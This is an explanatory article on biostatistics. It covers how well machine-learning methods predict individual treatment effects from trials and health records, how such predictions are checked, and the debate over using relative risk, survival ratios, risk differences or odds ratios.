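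Frequent visits can also distort recorded outcomes. Suppose 8% of patients in each of two drug groups develop cancer, but one drug requires regular check-ups. If doctors find 90% of the cancers in that group and 75% in the other, the recorded risks will be 7.2% and 6.0%, giving a relative risk of 1.20 even though the drugs have the same effect. Death is much less vulnerable to this error because deaths are registered whether or not patients visit a GP.

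When the measurement is the exposure, having few readings tends to shrink the estimated effect. Rao's study of blood pressure in diabetes averaged each patient's readings over a year, and a single reading reflects a patient's usual pressure less reliably than an average of ten. If half of the variation between patients' averages were random fluctuation, the estimated effect would shrink by roughly half on a logarithmic scale, turning a relative risk of 0.80 into about 0.89. This could be another reason the study found a smaller difference than the BPROAD trial.

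The overlap problem compounds when a study follows treatment over time. If patients have a 90% chance of staying on a drug each month, overlap looks adequate at any one visit, but only 8% will still be taking it after two years, so each of them has a weight of about 12.5. Errors multiply too, and a model that overstates the weight by 10% every month will triple it within a year. *Deep Doubly Debiased Longitudinal Effect Estimation with ICE G-Computation* gives this compounding as one reason deep-learning methods that rely on a treatment model often perform poorly over long periods with limited data.

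## Can a predicted effect for an individual patient be trusted?

The Oxford studies report effects averaged over thousands of patients, but a doctor has to decide how to treat one. A network with two outcome heads can estimate the effect for that patient by subtracting one predicted risk from the other. This estimate can be inaccurate even when the average is accurate. In the worked example of TMLE, the correction fixed the average but moved the prediction for severe patients further from the truth.

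An individual effect is harder to predict than a risk because, as Hoogland and colleagues point out, the predicted risks with and without treatment both have to be right. Suppose a model predicts a 24% risk of death without a drug and 20% with it. An error of three percentage points in either figure would hardly matter to someone who only wanted to know the risk, but it could change the predicted benefit from four points to seven or to one.

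An estimate for one type of patient also uses less data than an estimate of the average effect. Suppose a trial measures its average effect with a standard error of one percentage point, and half of the patients are women. The standard error is then about 1.4 points for each sex, and 2 points for the difference between the sexes. The trial would need four times as many patients to measure that difference as precisely as the average. A model that uses a dozen patient characteristics has to estimate many such differences, and some will look large by chance.

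Hoogland and colleagues simulated trials of a drug that reduced everyone's odds of a bad outcome by the same proportion. Models that allowed the effect to vary between patients still predicted harm for some of them. This happened in the small and medium-sized trials, which had 400 and 1,200 patients, even when the models penalised large coefficients.

### How to check an effect that nobody can observe

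Researchers can't compare a predicted individual effect with the real one, so they check the predictions in groups. They divide patients into perhaps five groups by predicted benefit and compare treated with untreated patients in each. The model is well calibrated if the observed differences match its predictions. For example, if it predicts a five-percentage-point reduction in deaths for the top group, the death rate in that group should be about five points lower among treated patients.

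The model must be tested on patients it was not trained on. In a trial, treatment is assigned at random, so treated and untreated patients within each group can be compared fairly. In routine records, the comparison within each group needs adjustment, and a hidden confounder can distort the prediction and the test in the same way.

One way to summarize this check is the calibration-based pseudo R-squared, which compares two errors. The first is the average gap between each group's predicted and observed effects. The second is what that gap would be if the analyst predicted the overall average effect for everyone. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the first error to the second. A model scores 1 if its predictions match the observed effects perfectly, 0 if it does no better than the overall average, and below 0 if it does worse.

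Another measure, c-for-benefit, tests whether a model ranks patients correctly. The analyst pairs each treated patient with a similar untreated one, often someone with the same predicted benefit. The observed benefit of a pair is +1 if only the untreated patient died, −1 if only the treated patient died, and 0 if their outcomes were the same. Four invented pairs show how it works:

| Pair | Predicted benefit | Treated patient | Untreated patient | Observed benefit |
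|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 points | survives | dies | +1 |
| B | 5 points | survives | survives | 0 |
| C | 3 points | survives | dies | +1 |
| D | 1 point | dies | survives | −1 |

There are six ways to compare two of these pairs. *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* defines a comparison as uninformative when the observed benefits are equal, which rules out A against C. In four of the other five comparisons, the pair with the larger observed benefit also had the larger predicted one. The exception is B against C. The score is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

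Scores on real patients are much lower, even for a good model, because the observed benefit of a pair is mostly chance. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 50% to 40% in half of the patients and does nothing for the rest, and a model identifies the two halves perfectly. Among patients the drug doesn't help, a quarter of pairs will show a benefit and a quarter will show harm. Counting ties in the prediction as half, the model would score only 0.53.

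A perfect model can even score below 0.5. Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Methodological concerns about “concordance-statistic for benefit” as a measure of discrimination*, give a hypothetical example of surgery for breast cancer:

| Tumour | Harmed | Unaffected | Helped | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low grade | 25% | 1% | 74% | 0.49 |
| High grade | 14% | 18% | 68% | 0.54 |

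The best possible model ranks high-grade patients first, because their average benefit is larger. But c-for-benefit counts only which of two patients did better, not by how much. Treatment helps low-grade patients more often, so they do better in slightly more of the comparisons, and the best model scores 0.491. The score also depends on how the analyst pairs patients. Xia and colleagues compared the scores from matching patients by their characteristics and from matching them by predicted benefit. The two scores usually differed by less than 0.05, but in some simulated populations they differed by as much as 0.25.

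A c-for-benefit near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence against a model. Poor calibration, or a large drop in c-for-benefit from training to test patients, is stronger evidence.

### Seventeen methods and two trials of aspirin

*Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026) applied these checks to two large trials of aspirin after a stroke. The International Stroke Trial randomised 19,435 patients, about half to 300 mg of aspirin a day for two weeks. The Chinese Acute Stroke Trial randomised 21,106 patients to 160 mg a day for four weeks or a placebo. Aspirin helped slightly in both trials, with about 13 fewer patients in every thousand dead or dependent on others after several weeks or months.

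The researchers gave 17 methods the characteristics recorded at the start of each trial. The two trials shared 16 of these, including age, blood pressure, level of consciousness and eight kinds of neurological deficit. Twelve of the methods were metalearners, which estimate treatment effects using ordinary prediction models. A T-learner fits separate models to treated and untreated patients, while an S-learner fits one model with the treatment as an input. An X-learner fits two models, uses them to fill in each patient's missing outcome, and then models the resulting differences. Three other methods were based on trees. The last two, CVAE and GANITE, were neural networks. CVAE is a variational autoencoder. In GANITE, one network generates the missing outcomes and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

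The methods trained on two thirds of the patients in a trial, and Chen and colleagues tested them on the rest. For death or dependency at six months in the International Stroke Trial, the scores included these:

| Method | C-for-benefit, training | C-for-benefit, test | Pseudo R-squared, training | Pseudo R-squared, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner, random forest | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
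| T-learner, logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
| X-learner, BART | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.062 | −0.014 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| CVAE | 0.522 | 0.491 | 0.622 | −0.879 |
| GANITE | 0.519 | 0.512 | −0.647 | −1.870 |

The random forest's training score of 0.972 is far higher than any real pattern in these patients could produce. A forest can nearly memorise its training patients, so if a treated patient died, it predicts a high risk with aspirin and therefore a harmful effect. The forest ranked new patients no better than chance. Its pseudo R-squared of −5.855 means its predictions were almost seven times as far from the observed group effects as the plain average was.

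GANITE's ranking score hardly fell between training and new patients, but it was close to chance in both. CVAE looked well calibrated in training but did worse than the plain average on new patients.

The X-learner with BART, which sums many small decision trees, is the partial exception. It remained calibrated on the test data, and its c-for-benefit was 0.522. With about 3,000 test pairs, that score varies by around 0.01 by chance, so 0.522 would be mildly encouraging as the only result, but it is less so as one of the best of 17 results.

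The failures recurred in other tests, and none of the methods performed reliably in all of them. Chen and colleagues trained on European patients and tested on the rest, repeated the analysis in the Chinese trial, and merged the two trials and split the patients at random. They also trained on each trial and tested on the other, using early deaths as the outcome.

Aspirin was assigned at random, so confounding can't explain this failure. A difference between training and test patients can't explain it either, because the methods also failed when the split was random. The most likely explanation is overfitting, in which a model treats chance patterns in its training data as if they held for new patients.

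The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. Even simple models predicted death and dependency accurately, and for most models the spread of predicted effects was similar in training and test patients. A third measure in the study, mbcb, also changed little for many methods. For a T-learner built on boosted trees, mbcb was 0.615 in training patients and 0.613 in test patients, while c-for-benefit fell from 0.657 to 0.491. Mbcb uses predicted outcomes instead of observed ones, so it can remain stable even when the predicted benefits are wrong.

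Hoogland and colleagues had already found a similar problem in data from part of the International Stroke Trial. They fitted one regression in which aspirin had the same odds ratio for everyone and another in which its effect could vary. The models' predicted risks had a correlation of 0.996, but only the second predicted that aspirin would harm a substantial share of patients. When they repeated the group check on resampled data, the results varied so much, with no clear trend, that they concluded neither model's individual effects could be trusted.

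### Was there anything to find?

Aspirin may have about the same effect on everyone. If so, no method could have found real variation in its effect, and the study would provide little evidence about drugs whose effects vary.

Chen and colleagues answer that aspirin's effect probably does vary. They cite evidence that the drug can cause bleeding in the brain, and that it is less effective at preventing blood cells from clumping in postmenopausal women than in men who have had a stroke. They acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive, and it doesn't show that the 16 to 19 characteristics in the data could identify the patients who respond differently. In their simulations, the methods also failed when the available characteristics had almost no influence on the effect.

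The test was too imprecise to detect modest variation in benefit. About 63% of the patients in Hoogland's analysis were dead or dependent at six months. At that rate, if Chen's test patients were divided into five groups, the observed effect in each would have a margin of error of about 5.4 percentage points, four times the average benefit of aspirin. The test could therefore miss a true benefit that ranged from zero in one group to three points in another.

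The study shows that these methods predict differences between patients that aren't there, though it doesn't prove that they can't find real ones. Imprecise test results can't account for a pseudo R-squared of −5.855, which means that the predicted effects varied far more than even the noisy observed ones. If aspirin helps everyone slightly, patients would do worse under a doctor who withheld it from those with a predicted harm than under one who gave it to all of them.

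The results apply less directly to the networks in the Oxford studies, because Chen and colleagues tested only two deep-learning methods, and neither was a Transformer or used a medical history as input. A longer history might contain characteristics that really change a drug's effect, but it would also give a network many more chances to find accidental patterns.

There is little direct evidence on neural networks that estimate individual treatment effects from health records. *Personalized Treatment Effect Estimation from Unstructured Data* (Arno and Demeester, 2025) used them on clinical notes, but tested them only on one fully synthetic and one semi-synthetic set of records. CPRD doesn't collect such notes, so this approach wouldn't currently work there.

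### What the standard benchmarks measure

Developers of these methods usually support them with simulations. The most popular simulation uses IHDP, a semi-synthetic dataset based on 747 children and their mothers, which Shalit and colleagues used to evaluate TARNet. TARNet and its relatives beat the causal forest on IHDP by a wide margin, and Curth and van der Schaar (2021) investigated why in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*

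The formula that generates the outcomes partly explains this. It combines a child's characteristics into a single number. The outcome with treatment rises in proportion to that number, while the outcome without treatment rises exponentially. Ignoring fixed constants, if the number goes from 1 to 4, the treated outcome also goes from 1 to 4, but the untreated one goes from 2.7 to 54.6. Because both outcomes depend on the same number, the formula suits a network whose two heads share a representation. Forests predict by averaging similar patients, so they do badly where the curve is steepest and there are few patients to average.

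The scoring adds to the networks' advantage. Researchers run the simulation 100 times with different coefficients and average the errors. The standard deviation of the individual effects ranges from 0.04 in one run to 51.51 in another, so a few extreme runs dominate the average. In runs where the effect varied little between individuals, the forests were more accurate than the networks.

Curth and van der Schaar then added the untreated outcome to the formula for the treated one, which made the treatment effect linear. After this small change, the causal forest became the most accurate of the main methods throughout, and the networks no longer had a clear advantage over forests.

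Another popular benchmark, from a 2016 competition, had the opposite bias. Its designers converted 27 counts into yes-or-no variables before generating the outcomes. This suits trees, which split patients at cut-offs. The networks received the original counts and did worse than the forests, but they improved substantially when Curth and van der Schaar gave them the converted variables.

A method's rank on one benchmark therefore depends largely on whether it suits the formula, and nobody knows the formula for real patients. *B-SLIM* (2026), a methods paper from November, still tests its model on IHDP, but it refers readers to this criticism and also reports calibration and how well each method ranks the children.

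*SurvHTE-Bench* (Noroozizadeh, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) is a broader benchmark that compares 53 methods for estimating individual effects on survival time. Its data include censoring, which occurs when a patient leaves the study or the study ends before the event happens. Censoring is common in health records but absent from IHDP. The benchmark uses 40 synthetic datasets, 10 semi-synthetic ones and two real ones. Some of the synthetic datasets have hidden confounding, poor overlap or censoring that depends on how long the patient would have survived.

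No method was best everywhere. An S-learner built on a neural survival model called DeepSurv had the best average rank, 5.17 out of 53. It did particularly well when censoring was heavy. In simulated trials where only 5% of patients received the treatment, T-learners for survival data came last among the 11 families of methods, alongside a neural network called SurvITE, because they had so few treated patients to learn from. With heavy censoring in one type of simulation, almost every method got even the average effect wrong.

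On the semi-synthetic data from intensive care patients, the choice of method hardly affected the error. With 88% of patients censored, the typical errors of the 11 method families ranged from 7.92 to 8.01.

One of the real datasets comes close to showing both potential outcomes. It contains 11,400 pairs of twins, and being the heavier twin counts as the treatment. Double machine learning ranked third among the method families on the synthetic data but was among the worst on the twin data. The lighter twin's outcome only approximates what would have happened to the heavier twin, but the drop in rank is another reason to distrust rankings from simulations.

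*SurvHTE-Bench* can show an analyst which methods fail under which conditions, but not which of those conditions hold for a particular drug and database. Its synthetic patients also have only five characteristics, and none of its datasets contains a dated medical history.

Other researchers are trying to evaluate models without knowing the true effects. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, build on a proposal to estimate the difference between two models' errors, which is easier than estimating either error alone. If the true effect for a patient is τ and two models predict a and b, the difference in squared error is

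(a − τ)² − (b − τ)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)τ

The square of the unknown effect cancels out when one model's squared error is subtracted from another's, so mistakes in estimating τ affect the comparison less. Suppose one model predicts a benefit of 10 points and another predicts 2, and the true benefit is 3. The squared errors are 49 and 1. The formula gives their difference as 100 − 4 − 2 × 8 × 3 = 48.

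Guo and colleagues add a way to estimate this difference that can still work when the outcome model is wrong, provided the propensity scores are accurate. In a trial these scores are known. In health records the method also requires assuming no hidden confounding. It shows only which of two models is better, and both may be poor. However, one of the two could be a simple baseline that predicts the average effect for everyone. If a model can't beat this baseline, there is no basis for using it to predict individual effects.

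### Choosing a diabetes drug

The best supporting evidence from routine records comes from type 2 diabetes. Most people start on metformin and later need another drug, and guidelines often leave several options open. *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing* (Dennis, Young and colleagues, 2025) used CPRD to predict which of five drug classes would lower a person's blood sugar most. The outcome, measured about a year after the person started the drug, was HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months.

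The model is a regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It allows nine characteristics, including age, sex, body mass index and kidney function, to change the relative effects of the drugs. The researchers chose these characteristics in advance, based on earlier studies and how the drugs are known to work. They fitted the model to 100,107 occasions when someone started one of the drugs.

They then tested the model on held-back regions of England and a held-back later period. They matched people who started the drug that the model ranked first with similar people who started another one. In the held-back regions, the predicted and observed average advantages were both 5.3 mmol/mol (observed range 4.9–5.7). In the later period, the model predicted 5.2 and the observed advantage was 5.0 (4.3–5.6).

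A rule to avoid DPP-4 inhibitors, one of the five classes, would capture part of this advantage without any individual predictions. They made up 39% of the prescriptions used to build the model, but the model ranked them first on only 12 of 212,166 occasions in the full data. A better test of the individual predictions is to compare two drug classes at a time in groups of patients sorted by the predicted difference between them. Dennis and colleagues did this for all ten pairs of classes in CPRD and found good agreement between predicted and observed differences.

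They also checked the model against three randomised trials. The most useful was TriMaster, in which each participant took three drugs in turn, in random order, so researchers could observe how the same person responded to each. This is usually the closest researchers can get to observing more than one potential outcome for a patient. The predicted advantage of the higher-ranked drug was 2.3 mmol/mol, and the observed advantage was 1.9 (1.4–2.4).

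Before making these comparisons, Dennis and colleagues had to adjust the model's average prediction for each drug because trial participants responded better than it had predicted, probably because they took their tablets more reliably. The trials are therefore a better test of how the differences between drugs vary from person to person than of the average differences.

No trial data were available for GLP-1 receptor agonists, the class the model ranked first most often (on 72% of occasions for women and 9% for men). Other trials support a stronger effect in women, but the evidence for the size of this difference is still mainly observational. The model also leaves out newer drugs such as tirzepatide, and it would probably need recalibrating for injected semaglutide.

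People who started the top-ranked drug had fewer heart and kidney problems over five years, but this is weaker evidence because the model often favours two drug classes known to protect the heart and kidneys regardless of their effect on blood sugar. Deaths from any cause were about the same, with a hazard ratio of 0.95 (0.83–1.09).

Treatment effects are easier to predict in diabetes than in stroke, partly because they are larger relative to the variation in outcomes. The expected benefit in diabetes, about 5 mmol/mol, is a third of the standard deviation of HbA1c after treatment. The benefit of aspirin in stroke, 1.3 percentage points, is about a thirty-seventh of the standard deviation of death or dependency, so a study needs well over a hundred times as many patients to detect it as to detect the diabetes benefit. In diabetes, biology also suggests which patient characteristics are likely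 to change the effect. SGLT2 inhibitors, for example, make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, so they work better in people with good kidney function.

Two reasonable models can give different predictions about who benefits. *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity* applied a causal forest and a regression model to the same 18,741 CPRD patients, who had started either a DPP-4 inhibitor or an SGLT2 inhibitor. The regression model predicted that 13% would do better on the DPP-4 inhibitor, while the causal forest predicted 0.3%.

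Predictions are also more reliable at the extremes. *Phenotype-based targeted treatment of SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists* describes a model for choosing between the two drug classes, built in CPRD and tested on 2,252 people in Scotland. Among the 81 people with a predicted advantage of more than 5 mmol/mol on an SGLT2 inhibitor, the observed advantage was 7.4 mmol/mol (0.1–14.8). Calibration was modest for people in the middle of the range, where the choice of drug matters least.

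These models use short lists of characteristics instead of reading patient histories with a neural network, and their developers tested them on people outside the training data. Their success shows that routine records can support individual predictions when the outcome is measured often and the effects differ substantially, but not that Targeted-BEHRT or a similar network could do the same for deaths.

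A favourable result in kidney disease is harder to interpret. Hölscher, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, used deep learning to measure features of kidney biopsies and an X-learner to estimate who would benefit from steroids. In 558 patients from a validation group, the estimated gain in time without progression was 0.43 years (0.18 to 0.73) for those with a high predicted benefit and about zero for the others (−0.005 years, −0.3 to 0.22). But doctors chose who received steroids. If their reasons differed between the two groups in ways the data don't capture, the same pattern could appear even if both groups responded equally to treatment.

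### Treating by baseline risk

A simpler approach is to assume that a drug has the same relative effect on everyone and predict only each patient's risk without it. The absolute benefit still varies with that risk. If a drug prevents a fifth of deaths, it lowers a 25% risk of death by five percentage points and a 5% risk by one. A predicted risk is also much easier to check than a predicted effect, because every untreated patient has an observed outcome to compare with the prediction.

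For aspirin, a model that assumed the same odds ratio for everyone predicted outcomes at least as well as models that let the effect vary between patients. Hoogland and colleagues compared the models by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, on patients left out of each resampled dataset. The regression with a single odds ratio had the best score, 0.17910. The two best models with varying effects scored 0.17921 and 0.17933. These differences are tiny, but they give no reason to prefer the models with varying effects.

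With an odds ratio of 0.90, aspirin would lower a 63% risk of death or dependency by about 2.5 percentage points and a 10% risk by about 0.9. The group check couldn't confirm differences this small either. But the constant-effect model predicts some benefit for both patients, so it avoids the most damaging error, withholding a useful drug because of a harm that doesn't exist.

Risk modelling, an intermediate option, allows the relative effect to change with the patient's overall risk but not with each characteristic separately. This leaves fewer differences to estimate, which reduces overfitting. However, every characteristic that raises the risk must also change the relative effect, in proportion to how much it raises the risk. Hoogland and colleagues see no clear biological reason for this. Risk modelling was not the best method in any of their simulations, but in those where the relative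 effect varied, the characteristics that changed it most had little influence on risk, which put risk modelling at a disadvantage.

Baseline risk is least useful for choosing between drugs that suit different people. A person's overall risk of diabetes complications wouldn't show that one drug depends on good kidney function or that another works better in women. In that case, it is worth modeling the treatment effects directly if there are enough patients to fit the model and a trial to test it. For a drug like aspirin, with a small benefit and no reliable way to identify who gains more, it is safer to predict the risk and apply the trial's average relative effect.

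## Why do clinicians use relative risk, and does it carry over between patients?

Applying a trial's average relative effect to a patient's own risk works only if that effect is about the same across patients. Rao and colleagues give two reasons for reporting Targeted-BEHRT's results as relative risks. Researchers had tested causal networks almost entirely on differences in outcome, and clinicians prefer relative risk because it "captures risk relative to baseline risk".

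The first reason has some support. Three years later, Boughdiri, Josse and Scornet (2025), in *Quantifying Treatment Effects*, still knew of no work that used standard doubly robust methods to estimate a population's relative risk from observational data. (They seem to have overlooked Targeted-BEHRT, which does something very similar.)

Rao and colleagues offer no citation or evidence for the second reason. If clinicians do prefer relative risk, that is a good reason to test estimators on that scale, but it doesn't show that expressing an estimate as a ratio makes it more robust.

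The explanation for the preference is also odd, because relative risk is the risk with treatment divided by the baseline risk, and the result doesn't show what the baseline was. A doctor who sees only a relative risk of 0.75 can't tell whether treatment cuts the risk from 20% to 15% or from 0.2% to 0.15%.

### Evidence of the preference

Huitfeldt (2022) makes the same claim in *Mindel C. Sheps*, writing that many clinicians prefer to think in terms of relative risk. The paper points to two influential guides: the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, and the GRADE guidelines for assessing evidence. Both tell clinicians to combine a relative risk with the patient's baseline risk.

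*Targeting relative risk heterogeneity with causal forests* (Shirvaikar, Storås and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 100 trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2018 and 2020. The trials used relative risk about twice as often as the risk difference to report subgroup effects.

This evidence shows what journals print and handbooks recommend, but not which measure doctors would choose if they were given both. They may just be used to the one they see most.

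Shirvaikar and colleagues suggest that people grasp relative risk ("five times higher risk") more easily than absolute risk ("a 4% increase in risk"), especially when the outcome is rare. They also describe a malaria trial in which patients' predicted risk of death ranged from under 1% to over 80%. On the absolute scale, a fall from 40% to 10% counts ten times as much as a fall from 4% to 1%, so the sickest patients dominate any search for subgroups that respond differently. Both falls cut the risk by 75%, so they count equally on the relative scale. This helps a researcher who wants to know whether the drug works differently in different people, but a doctor with a limited supply should still give it to the patients at 40%.

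Relative risk also combines more sensibly across groups of patients than its main alternative, the odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio is the odds with treatment divided by the odds without it. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR “portable” in meta-analysis?*, adapt a standard example in which an exposure raises the risk from 20% to 40% in half of a population and from 60% to 80% in the other half. The odds ratio is 2.67 in each half but 2.25 in the whole population, even without confounding. The relative risks are 2.0 and 1.33 in the two halves, and the overall relative risk is between them, at 1.5.

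Statisticians call a measure collapsible if the population's value is a weighted average of the subgroups' values. Relative risk and the risk difference are collapsible, but the odds ratio is not.

### How the scale affects doctors' decisions

Boughdiri and colleagues give the example of a treatment that cuts mortality from 3% to 1%. It saves two patients in a hundred in absolute terms, but the relative risk sounds more impressive because untreated patients are three times as likely to die. *What's the Risk* points out that a relative risk of 2 describes both a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 45% to 90%, so the ratio exaggerates the first change and may understate the second.

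*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) cites two experiments from 1992, by Naylor and colleagues and by Forrow and colleagues, in which doctors were more willing to treat when the benefit was described in relative terms. Doctors' preference for relative risk is therefore a weak argument for reporting it alone, since it can make them overestimate a treatment's benefit.

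### Does relative risk vary less between populations?

The main argument for relative risk is that it is more stable across groups of patients. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in every group, the estimate from one trial is enough to predict its effect in any of them.

Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with trial data on blood pressure treatment and stroke over five years:

| Baseline risk of stroke | Relative risk | Odds ratio | Absolute reduction | Patients treated to prevent one stroke |
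|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 points | 167 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.55 | 8 points | 13 |

The relative risk is the same in both groups, but the absolute reduction differs by a factor of 13. A doctor who applied the second group's 8-point reduction to someone with a 1.5% risk would predict a negative probability of stroke.

Colnet and colleagues chose this one treatment as an illustration. Deeks looked for a general pattern across a sample of 114 meta-analyses in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (2002). For treatments meant to prevent a harmful event, the trials with the highest baseline risk showed the greatest absolute benefit, which is the pattern a constant relative risk would produce. Deeks also warned that the right measure can depend on why the baseline risk varies, and that in some cases the choice will remain uncertain. Shirvaikar and colleagues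 cite two further analyses, from 1998 and 2002, in which relative risk carried over well between populations. They also cite later work that found settings where the risk difference or odds ratio is probably more stable.

Some of the evidence against the risk difference may come from how researchers test it. They commonly count how often a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that all trials in a meta-analysis share the same effect. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) cites critics who have pointed out that such tests can be expected to reject more often for risk differences than for odds ratios.

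Comparing how much relative risks and odds ratios vary between trials can also mislead. Suppose two trials both have a baseline risk of 50%, and treatment lowers it to 40% in one and 30% in the other. The relative risks are 0.80 and 0.60, and the odds ratios are 0.67 and 0.43. On the logarithmic scale that meta-analysts use, the odds ratios are about 50% further apart than the relative risks, although both pairs describe the same results.

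The case for a constant relative risk is also almost entirely empirical. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, note that doctors generally accept the assumption without a theory to support it. They propose an alternative, as a hypothesis to test, derived from standard models of how the response to a drug changes with its dose. In their model, patients at moderate risk gain more from treatment than those at low or high risk. If that were true of a particular drug, a constant relative risk would overstate its benefit to patients at high risk.

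### Counting deaths or survivors

A constant relative risk also raises the question of which outcome to count. A drug that lowers mortality from 2% to 1% halves the risk of death, but it raises the chance of survival only from 98% to 99%, a ratio of 1.01. Statisticians call this second figure the survival ratio. The two ratios describe the same trial, but they give very different predictions for a patient whose baseline risk of death is 60%:

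| Trial result | Assumed constant | Predicted risk of death with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths fall from 2% to 1% | Relative risk, 0.50 | 30% |
| Deaths fall from 2% to 1% | Survival ratio, 1.01 | 59.6% |
| Deaths rise from 1% to 2% | Relative risk, 2.0 | 120% |
| Deaths rise from 1% to 2% | Survival ratio, 0.99 | 60.4% |

The 120% is impossible, and statisticians have long objected to relative risk for this reason.

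In 1958, Mindel Sheps, a Canadian doctor and biostatistician, proposed solving this problem by counting deaths when a treatment helps and survivors when it harms. A beneficial drug can save only people who would otherwise have died, so they belong in the denominator. For a harmful drug, the denominator is the people who would otherwise have lived, since they are the only ones it can kill.

Huitfeldt uses the polio vaccine as an example. If the vaccine never causes polio, the relative reduction in cases equals the share of would-be cases that it prevents. The relative increase in people without polio has no such meaning.

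For harm, Colnet and colleagues use the example of Russian roulette. Each round kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have survived the period. If b is the risk of dying from other causes, the total risk is b + (1 − b)/6. In two groups with different baseline risks, this gives:

| Baseline risk | Risk with roulette | Risk difference | Relative risk | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
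| 1% | 17.5% | 16.5 points | 17.5 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 | 0.83 |

The revolver is equally dangerous to everyone, but only the survival ratio is the same in both groups.

In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) consider penicillin for a throat infection. It can prevent rheumatic fever, a complication of the infection, but in a few people it causes anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Whether penicillin prevents rheumatic fever may depend on the strain of bacteria. If the share of susceptible strains is similar in two groups of patients, and unrelated to their baseline risk, the relative risk of rheumatic fever will be similar in both groups.

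Anaphylaxis from penicillin depends instead on who is allergic. Hardly anyone has the reaction without the drug, so a relative risk is useless for predicting it. Multiplying a baseline risk of zero by any ratio gives zero, a problem that *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) calls a "zero-constraint". The survival ratio does not have this problem. If one person in 5,000 is allergic, penicillin multiplies everyone's chance of avoiding the reaction by 0.9998, whatever the baseline risk.

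Sheps's rule requires two assumptions that Huitfeldt and colleagues call strong. The first is that the treatment never has the opposite effect on anyone. Aspirin probably violates this, since it can prevent a stroke caused by a clot but can also cause one through bleeding. The second is that the factors that determine who responds are unrelated to baseline risk. This fails if, for example, patients with advanced disease are both more likely to die and less able to respond.

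The rule also requires knowing whether the treatment helps or harms before choosing the measure. A "switch relative risk" bases the choice on the estimated effect, using deaths when it is beneficial and survivors when it is harmful. But an analysis of health records can get the direction wrong, as all four methods did for beta-blockers, and the analyst would then choose the wrong denominator as well.

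### When subgroups respond differently

Colnet and colleagues worked out what an analyst needs to know to carry each measure from one population to another. If the relative risk is the same in every subgroup, it carries over unchanged. If it isn't, the population's relative risk is a weighted average in which subgroups with a higher baseline risk count for more:

Population relative risk = sum over subgroups of [share of population × (subgroup's baseline risk / population's baseline risk) × subgroup's relative risk]

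Suppose a drug lowers the risk from 10% to 9% in patients with mild disease, a relative risk of 0.9, and from 30% to 15% in those with severe disease, a relative risk of 0.5. In a hospital where half of the patients have severe disease, the average risk falls from 20% to 12%, a relative risk of 0.60. In a general practice where a tenth have severe disease, it falls from 12% to 9.6%, a relative risk of 0.80. The drug has the same effect on each type of patient in both places, but a GP who used the hospital's figure would expect the average risk in the practice to fall by 40%, when it actually falls by 20%.

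The GP would need each subgroup's baseline risk, relative risk and size to convert the hospital's relative risk to one for the practice. The risk difference is simpler to convert because it is the average of the subgroups' risk differences, weighted by size. It is 8 points in the hospital (half of 1 plus half of 15) and 2.4 points in the practice.

Colnet and colleagues conclude that the risk difference is easier to generalise because an analyst has to adjust only for characteristics that change the risk difference, and can ignore those that affect only the baseline risk. They prove that, among collapsible measures, the risk difference (or a rescaled version of it) is the only one that can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline risk both within subgroups and in the whole population.

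The theorem is compatible with the evidence that relative risk is more stable, because it concerns how much an analyst has to adjust for when the size of the risk difference doesn't depend on the baseline risk. For an event such as death, the risk difference usually does depend on it. A drug that prevents 40% of strokes prevents more of them where strokes are common, so anything that raises the risk of stroke also changes the risk difference. Colnet and colleagues acknowledge this for yes-or-no outcomes. They show that when a treatment only ever helps, the relative risk within a subgroup depends only on the share of would-be events that the treatment prevents. When a treatment only ever harms, the survival ratio within a subgroup depends only on the share of would-be survivors that the treatment kills.

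Relative risk is therefore a reasonable first choice for estimating a preventive drug's effect on an individual patient. A population's average relative risk is harder to carry over, because it depends on which patients were in that population and how ill they were.

### The dispute with supporters of the odds ratio

In 2020 a group led by Suhail Doi, an epidemiologist at Qatar University, called for researchers to stop using relative risk altogether. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, argue that it measures how common the outcome is as well as how strong the effect is. If b is the baseline risk and OR the odds ratio, then

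Relative risk = OR / (1 + b × (OR − 1))

In a hypothetical example, the odds ratio for lung cancer in smokers compared with non-smokers is 2.42 at every baseline risk. The relative risk is 2.24 at a baseline risk of 6%, 1.61 at 35%, and 1.11 at 83%. As the outcome becomes more common, the relative risk approaches 1 even though the odds ratio stays the same.

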